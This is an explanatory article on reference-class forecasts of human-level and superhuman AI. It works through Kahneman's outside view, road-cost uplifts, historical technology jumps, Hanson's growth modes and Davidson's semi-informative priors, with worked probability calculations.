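# Reference-class forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI

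## What is a reference-class forecast, and what would count as human-level AI?

A reference-class forecast predicts how a case will turn out from how similar past cases turned out, before the forecaster considers the details of the new case. The similar cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate. Governments use such forecasts to budget for roads and railways. People have also tried to use them to predict whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human beings, with comparisons from the history of technology, the evolution of intelligence and the workings of the human brain.

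### The textbook committee

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team met every Friday for about a year and produced an outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

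Next he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked to rank the present team against the others, Fox put it slightly below average. The members argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years to finish. The ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then, and no school ever used the book.

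Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's approach the inside view, which means forecasting from the steps and causes of the particular case, such as the number of chapters left and the months each would take. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The inside view went wrong because it left out the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that held up the work. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but a long project will probably meet some such trouble, and the other teams' completion times already included those delays. Fox knew those times when he wrote down his first estimate, yet it was close to everyone else's.

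The story is weak evidence. Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this case "surely a fluke". The reference class came from one man's memory, and the numbers differ between accounts. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a version in which the chance of failure was 50%. Kahneman's case rests on the more general point that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. He treats the class average as a baseline to adjust. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess that she is of average height for women there, and should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

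### From a class of cases to a number

Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable with the new project. The forecaster then compiles the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it.

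For roads, Flyvbjerg's class held 172 completed projects. The final cost was at most 10 percent above the estimate in 40 percent of them, and at most 32 percent above it in 80 percent. If planners estimate a new motorway at £100 million and will accept a 20 percent risk of going over budget, they should set aside £132 million. If they will accept a 50 percent risk, £115 million is enough. They don't have to predict specific problems, such as which contractor will fail or where the ground is soft. They may add a smaller margin only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

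A reference-class forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. In Flyvbjerg's data, average cost overruns were 20.4 percent for roads, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7 percent for rail. He classes guided buses on wheels as roads and guided buses on tracks as rail, so keeping the risk of an overrun to one in five requires a budget uplift of 32 percent for the first and 57 percent for the second.

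More data can also change the forecast. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, rebuilt the road class for the British government with 977 projects from around the world. The median overrun was 16 percent, close to the old uplift for even odds, but the uplift needed to cover 80 percent of projects rose from 32 to 47 percent. Among the 202 British projects alone, it was 37 percent. At that 80 percent level, the £100 million motorway now needs £147 million if the planner uses all the projects, or £137 million if the planner uses only the British ones. The consultancy, which has some stake in the method because it maintains the database, concludes that reference classes beat other techniques only where the past projects resemble the new one, are large enough and are numerous enough. It considers fewer than 20 cases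 too few.

### Base rates, analogies, trends and causal models

Arguments about the future of AI often mix four kinds of reasoning. Only one of them, reasoning from a base rate, is an outside view in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, though people now use "outside view" for several of the others.

A base rate is the share of cases that had a given outcome, counting failures as well as successes. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 comparably ambitious research programs had reached their goal within fifty years, a forecaster in the 1950s could have started by giving AI research a 10 percent chance of doing the same. A list of programs compiled from memory will favor those that succeeded, which makes the base rate too high.

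A forecaster who relies on a single analogy has only one case and so can't calculate a frequency. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a popular analogy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, so AI may also be slow to show up in economic statistics. They add that the analogy may fail because software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. With only one case, a forecaster has no range of outcomes from which to judge how much that difference matters.

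Trend extrapolation extends past measurements of the technology being forecast, without using data from other technologies. For example, the evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. At a 50 percent success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continues, AI systems could complete week-long projects at that success rate by the late 2020s, or sooner if the recent acceleration lasts. A forecaster could add an outside view by finding the base rate at which similar trends in other fields continued for another five years.

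A causal model sets out a mechanism and computes what follows from it. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, this speeds up the arrival of better systems, and those take over more of the work. This approach lets critics see every assumption. But Sarma and colleagues note that the assumptions about how fast and how far AI can take over research tasks are highly uncertain and largely determine the result.

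### Why AI is a hard case

A road planner can consult hundreds of finished roads, but nobody has a list of finished human-level AI projects and how long each took, so the forecaster has to use a reference class drawn from something else. Flyvbjerg says that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects, by which he means projects that are new to a particular place but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram. He concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast based on precedent can miss an outcome unlike any before it.

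The road planner also knows to correct cost estimates upward, because they have been too low on average for as long as there are data. A forecaster of human-level AI has no such record for the event itself, so they cannot assume that other people's predicted dates are too early or too late.

A road is finished when traffic runs on it, but it is harder to say when AI has reached human level, because AI systems have patterns of strengths and weaknesses that no human shows. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general human ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

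### Three finishing lines

Human-level AI means AI that does virtually all cognitive tasks as well as people do. Forecasters who care about its use also require that it do the work for no more than a person would charge. "Cognitive" excludes work that needs a body, such as plumbing.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about a harder target, "high-level machine intelligence". Machines reach it when, unaided, they can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes only tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and it requires that such machines be feasible, not that anyone has adopted them. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much lower bar, machines that can carry out most human professions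 at least as well as a typical human. The meaning of a forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence" therefore depends on which definition the respondents were given.

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition includes no test of ability. Forecasters often translate that change into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

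A system that could do any job a person can do through a computer, as well as a competent professional and for the same money, would be human-level AI even if it could not control a robot. It would not be high-level machine intelligence in Grace and colleagues' sense, because it could not lay bricks and would be neither better nor cheaper than people at desk work. It could still be transformative, depending on how its owners used it. The economy would not change while they kept it inside the laboratory, but it might change a great deal if they later ran millions of copies.

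Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a capability first exists, when organizations use it widely, and when its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. The term "AGI" is also ambiguous. The same review lists eight definitions in circulation and adopts one based on "most economically valuable work". Karnofsky's transformative AI is another. The dates given in surveys also shift by decades depending on the definition.

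"Superhuman" is similarly ambiguous. A system can be better than the best human at one task and useless at everything else. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and whose grasp of them, they write, far exceeds any person's. "Superhuman" can also mean better than humans across cognitive tasks generally. In a survey quoted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni called this superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Shah and colleagues plan for something in between, "Exceptional AGI", which would at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks but could still be outperformed by the very best people.

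An AI system becomes human-level only when its weakest important skill reaches human level. Because its abilities are uneven, it may have surpassed every human at its strongest skills long before then.

### Units of computation

Several forecasts use FLOP to compare machines with brains, or future training runs with past ones. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training, the process by which a system learns from data, is measured in total FLOP, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The two measures are easy to confuse, as Sarma and colleagues do in a footnote.

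Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. This fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance is algorithmic progress, and effective compute takes it into account:

effective compute = physical computation × gain from algorithmic progress

The computation used to train the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At the lower rate, if better algorithms also halved the computation needed for the same performance each year, effective compute would grow eightfold a year. After three years it would have risen by a factor of 512, compared with 64 for physical computation alone.

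### How to score a forecast

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event will have happened. For a group, it can also mean the middle of the members' dates, or the date when their combined probability reaches 50 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a combined probability curve to 1,714 responses from 2023, and it reached 50 percent for high-level machine intelligence in 2047. Respondents were asked to assume no major disruption to science. A median of 2047 leaves a 50 percent chance that the event will happen later or never.

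Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, she is well calibrated at 70 percent. Calibration alone does not make her useful, since she could achieve it by giving the local base rate of rain every morning.

The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 percent:

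- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 80 percent averages 0.16 if she is right four times in five, but 0.34 if she is right only half the time, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by misstating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

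Both measures need many questions with known answers. The arrival of human-level AI will provide only one, and a single outcome cannot distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, just as the textbook committee's eight years could not prove the outside view correct. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as whether a system will pass a given test by a given year, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at these may not carry over to a vaguer event decades away.

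## How long did comparable technologies take, and how suddenly did they arrive?

Forecasters often use other inventions as a reference class for human-level AI. Powered flight and nuclear weapons are common choices because many people at the time thought they were impossible before engineers built them.

### Flight, the bomb and fusion

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a flying machine with fixed wings and separate propulsion. Otto Lilienthal began gliding in 1891 and died after a crash in 1896. That year Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. The Wright brothers started work in 1899, tested gliders from 1900 and flew under power in December 1903, nine days after Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac for the second time. Piloted, powered flight therefore took 104 years from Cayley's sketch, 12 from Lilienthal's first glides,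 or 4 from the start of the Wrights' work.

The atomic bomb came faster: the US Army tested one in July 1945, twelve years after Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and six and a half years after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. According to *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, physicists mostly came to think a bomb plausible from about 1939. Within a few years the United States was spending heavily on one, and the total came to roughly 1 percent of a year's national output. A team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

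AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so they have been working on AI for at most seventy years. In this respect AI looks more like flight than like nuclear weapons, which nobody had spent decades trying and failing to build before 1939. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that no one had considered and rejected the investment, because a few years earlier even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible.

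Flight and the bomb also both succeeded. A list of completed technologies leaves out projects like fusion power, an error known as survivorship bias. Physicists began serious research on fusion power in the early 1950s, and no power station runs on it yet. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that physicists would control fusion within two decades. In 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the capsule released.

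Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report by Tom Davidson, lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and did build. The median took 75 years, and six of the 11 took that long or less. If the list also included 11 equally ambitious projects that had each run for more than a century without success, the share finished within 75 years would fall from just over half to 27 percent (6 of 22). Davidson acknowledges that the list includes only successes, and his cautious estimate gives an effort like AI research only a 25 percent chance of success in its first hundred years. Reviewers of his report proposed less favorable comparisons for AI, such as the ancient ambitions of immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only the last.

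### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematicians keep better records of unsolved problems. A conjecture is a statement that has been proposed as true but not yet proved or refuted. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a sample of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. In 2014, AI Impacts had recorded when each one was posed and, if it had been resolved, when. In 2020, the group checked which of the remaining conjectures mathematicians had resolved since.

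Bergal used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, to include the conjectures that were still open. At each age, the method finds the fraction of the remaining open conjectures that mathematicians settled, then reduces the estimated share still open by that fraction. A conjecture posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 counts as open up to age 70, then leaves the calculation without counting as settled.

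The resulting curve closely fits an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years. The implied chance that mathematicians resolve a given open conjecture in the next year is

1 − 2<sup>−1/117</sup> ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170.

At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 26 percent of conjectures within 50 years and 45 percent within 100. An exponential curve also means that a conjecture open for two centuries is as likely to be settled next year as one posed last week.

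The sample has biases in both directions. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. They may also remember the hardest ones best, which would make it too low. Few of the conjectures are very old, so the curve is less reliable at long durations. Davidson considers these data better than those for any of his other reference classes, but he gives the class the least weight because he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building a general AI system. A conjecture needs only one proof, which others can check, whereas AI research may be more like a large collection of such problems together with a lot of engineering.

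Bergal's half-life may be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The half-life comes from a period when mathematicians worked without such help.

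### Measuring a jump

A long effort can end in a sudden leap or a gradual climb, and the difference matters because a gradual climb gives warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looks for leaps in the records of past technologies. It measures a discontinuity, meaning a jump in a technology's performance, in years of progress at the earlier rate:

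discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the trend was exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

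The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if, in their judgment, it broke clearly from a well-defined trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends studied as 37 in its introduction and 38 in its summary. The study's main page, which AI Impacts last updated in March 2021, also gives 38. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. The study attributes 88 such jumps to 63 events, since one event can affect several trends. Ten of the events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

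| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
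| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 |

These sizes depend on how the researchers extend the old trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve. If all ships were following that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

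### Two jumps up close

Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic non-stop in a modified bomber in 1919. They took around 16 hours, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. But aircraft had not suddenly become fast. Grace points out that the Wrights' machine could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that liners matched in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead for the study to count.

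Early aircraft could not cross the Atlantic, because they flew only hundreds of feet and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without changing the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Once they had the range, all of those gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Human-level AI could arrive just as suddenly if one weak skill holds a system back, as short range held back aircraft.

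A jump like this can be foreseen. Grace observes that an unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft in the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a leap in the speed record once rockets could fly that far.

Nuclear weapons differ because no slower trend was building up to them. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500, about eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, those would have taken about 5,500 years. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and other assumptions about the trend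 still give more than 3,000. AI Impacts attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

In 1945, atomic bombs were not a breakthrough in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's cost. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Anyone forecasting a "sudden" arrival of AI likewise has to specify what will be sudden, because ability at a task and the cost of doing it can change at different rates.

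People who compare AI with nuclear weapons sometimes have in mind a single nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as workers add material. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this from the historical leap in explosives. The comparison with a pile is about what one AI system might do once it exists, so the 7,000-year figure is not evidence for it.

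### How often should a forecaster expect a jump?

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump. That is too high for a base rate, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They thought of inventions with a reputation for suddenness, searched online and invited suggestions, with a bounty for good ones. Suppose the 38 trends came from a pool of 200 and the other 162 contained no large jumps. The true rate would then be 6 percent. AI Impacts calls its figures a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends, though it warns that it may have missed jumps in some trends because it followed them only for short periods.

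*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the post supposes, the share falls to 8 percent.

The 32 percent chance of a jump applies to a trend's whole recorded history, not to the next few decades. The trends averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which comes to a 3 percent chance over thirty years. But that average includes long stretches of ancient history with hardly any data, and most of the jumps in the study came after 1800. Such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend.

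Some measures jump more often than others. Grace separates the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that tracked a product's main performance. Builders can push one feature to an extreme if they sacrifice the rest, as the Germans apparently did with the Paris Gun, which fired a small payload inaccurately and wore out its barrels. General cognitive ability seems closer to a measure of main performance than to a product feature, which is some reason to expect it to improve more smoothly.

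The study includes only two trends from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the accuracy of image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest, though only two years of earlier results existed for comparison. Progress looks smooth partly because of how the study measures jumps. If a capability doubles every year, an invention must improve it about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> to count as a large one. The study would not record a jump of two or three years' progress, which could matter a great deal in such a field.

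Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. That rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discoveries of the 1980s and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. The pyramids were an exception. After the burst of building that began with Djoser, nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

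### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for changes in the world economy's growth rate. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything humanity produces, going back to two million BC. For most of that time, the estimates come from population figures and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. He fitted the series with a few exponential curves, each representing a "mode" of growth, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

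| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

In his preferred version, an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* combine as

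world product = (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, the two add up. A higher *a* makes the switch between them more abrupt, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The best fit has a sharp change from foraging to farming (*a* = 2.4) and a slow one from farming to industry (*a* = 0.094).

Hanson estimates the speed of the next mode by assuming that it will outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He estimates the date by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. This works less well, because the foraging and farming figures put the next transition in 1996 and 1976, which have already passed. The figure for brains puts it in 2072. Counting the doublings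 of each mode's own curve while that mode dominates gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson tested the method by fitting it to the data up to 1900. His preferred version implied that world product would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. The version also misplaced the industrial transition by forty years, though its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost right. He concludes that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

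Later growth offers another check. In the full fit, the industrial curve catches up with the old one in 2020. At that point, the economy should grow at about half the industrial rate, doubling roughly every 12.6 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is much slower than the fit predicts.

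The sample is small, since three modes of economic growth give only two transitions. Hanson gets a third by including brains, but he admits that brain growth isn't obviously growth in world product. The consultants who rebuilt the reference class for British road projects considered fewer than 20 cases too few, and they had far better data. The number of modes is also debatable. A simple sum of curves fits the history almost as well, but it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson finds hard to interpret. With that mode included, the next doubling time could range from under three weeks to four years.

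Hanson replies that the three speed-ups are strikingly alike, and that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic. The conclusion also holds even if the estimated speed is far off. If the next mode doubled output only every two years and lasted twenty doublings, longer than any mode so far, it would be over in forty years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), the later version of the paper, is more cautious in one respect, saying the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. Shah and colleagues still cite the work as pointing to explosive growth toward the middle of this century. However, it forecasts an economic acceleration, which is close to Karnofsky's "transformative AI". Hanson suggests that computers might cause this acceleration by replacing human labor, but nothing in the growth record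 identifies the cause.

Roodman avoids counting transitions by treating the acceleration as continuous. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, roughly as

growth rate = *s* × (world product)<sup>*B*</sup>

Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by nearly half. With any *B* above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time, and his median date for this is 2047. Since infinite output would break the laws of physics, he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output could either collapse or greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI.

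Curves of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year. Hanson's own hyperbolic fit reached infinity in 2004. American output per person has grown very steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7 percent a year, whereas continuous acceleration would imply a rising growth rate.

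The better defense of these forecasts is that economists can explain why growth would accelerate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes Michael Kremer's model, in which a larger population has more ideas, and better technology then supports a larger population. It also describes Charles Jones's reply that new ideas yield diminishing returns, which makes an explosion harder to achieve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from growth in research effort rather than from past transitions. It says that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans, so once the two are comparable in size, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. This causal model holds only if AI systems can do the research, which counting earlier growth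 modes cannot establish.

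## How can decades without success be turned into a probability?

AI researchers have been trying to build human-level systems since 1956 without success. The histories of other technologies give a rough idea of how long such an effort might take, but they don't show how much seventy years of failure should lower the odds of success in the next ten. The failures may mean that success is far off, or they may mean very little if the goal was always likely to take a century or more.

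### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing past successes by past trials gives 100 percent, which is far too confident for someone who has seen only two sunrises. For something that has never happened, the same division gives zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids both answers by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

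chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

After two sunrises in two days, the rule gives a 3/4 chance of a third. It follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first trial. Each failure then makes low values of *p* more likely.

To apply the rule to AI, treat each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed, the chance in 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

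65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves a 20 percent chance of success by the end of 2036.

But the same rule gives absurd answers for the early years, implying a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of AI research and a 91 percent chance (1 − 1/11) within the first ten. The answers also depend on how we divide up time. If a trial lasts a month, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent, and if it lasts two years, the chance falls to 83 percent.

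The rule goes wrong because it uses only the record of successes and failures. We also know that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, just as we know that a building finished a month ago will probably stand for much longer than another month.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his 2021 summary of the longer study for Coefficient Giving, keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means human-level AI that costs no more than a person would for the same work. After *N* failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives 1/(*N* + 2). Davidson replaces the 2 with a larger number, *m*:

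chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(*N* + *m*)

Before any failures, this equals 1/*m*. He calls that the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort.

The chance that the next trial fails is (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m*). If it does, the chance that the one after it also fails is (*N* + *m*)/(*N* + *m* + 1). When we multiply *k* of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

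chance of success within *k* trials = 1 − (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m* − 1 + *k*).

In Davidson's example, the first-trial probability is 1/100, 64 years have passed without success, and 16 remain until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 1 − 163/179, or about 9 percent. The formula can also be used to translate a first-trial probability into years of effort. With *m* = 300, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after 299 years.

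The table repeats the calculation from the end of 2026, when *N* will be 70. The figures in the two right-hand columns are calculated from the formula, and Davidson did not publish them. They assume that nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from end of 2020 | By 2036, from end of 2026 (arithmetic) | By 2042, from end of 2026 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
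| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen mainly because six of the sixteen years have passed. The chance over a new sixteen-year period is almost the same as before. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the following year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

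Decades of failure therefore lower the estimates of people who started out optimistic the most. Someone who began with Laplace's 50 percent has had to lower that estimate by nearly all of its original value. Someone who began with 1/1,000 is still at 1/1,070 after seventy years, so their pessimism about 2036 comes almost entirely from what they assumed in 1956. If a skeptic thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely, the long record of failure can't be the main reason.

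A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Coefficient Giving's full report calls it the number of virtual successes, *v*, a name taken from the imaginary success in Laplace's rule. After *N* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*m* + *N*/*v*), where 1/*m* is the first-trial probability. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. The estimate falls to 1/1,100 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/200 if *v* is 1, and to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

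Davidson finds the second-to-last change too small and the last too large, and mostly uses *v* = 1. He credits the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, with linking the choice of *v* to reference classes. If the classes give different estimates of how hard AGI is, the forecaster should be less sure of the first-trial probability and use a lower *v*. Lowering *v* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the table's 8.9 percent to 6.4 percent and its 4.2 percent to 3.6 percent.

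### Four reference classes

The forecast now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | at least 1/1,000 | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
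| Other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | 25% | least |

The class of ambitious technologies gets the most weight because AGI has been a central aim of AI research since it began, and most experts think it is possible. Scientists have often reached such goals within decades. In 1927 nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, but by 1957 biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. In the summary, Davidson concludes only that AGI deserved at least a 5 percent chance in its first fifty years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/1,000. The longer Coefficient Giving report sets the floor lower, at 1/3,000, and gives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.

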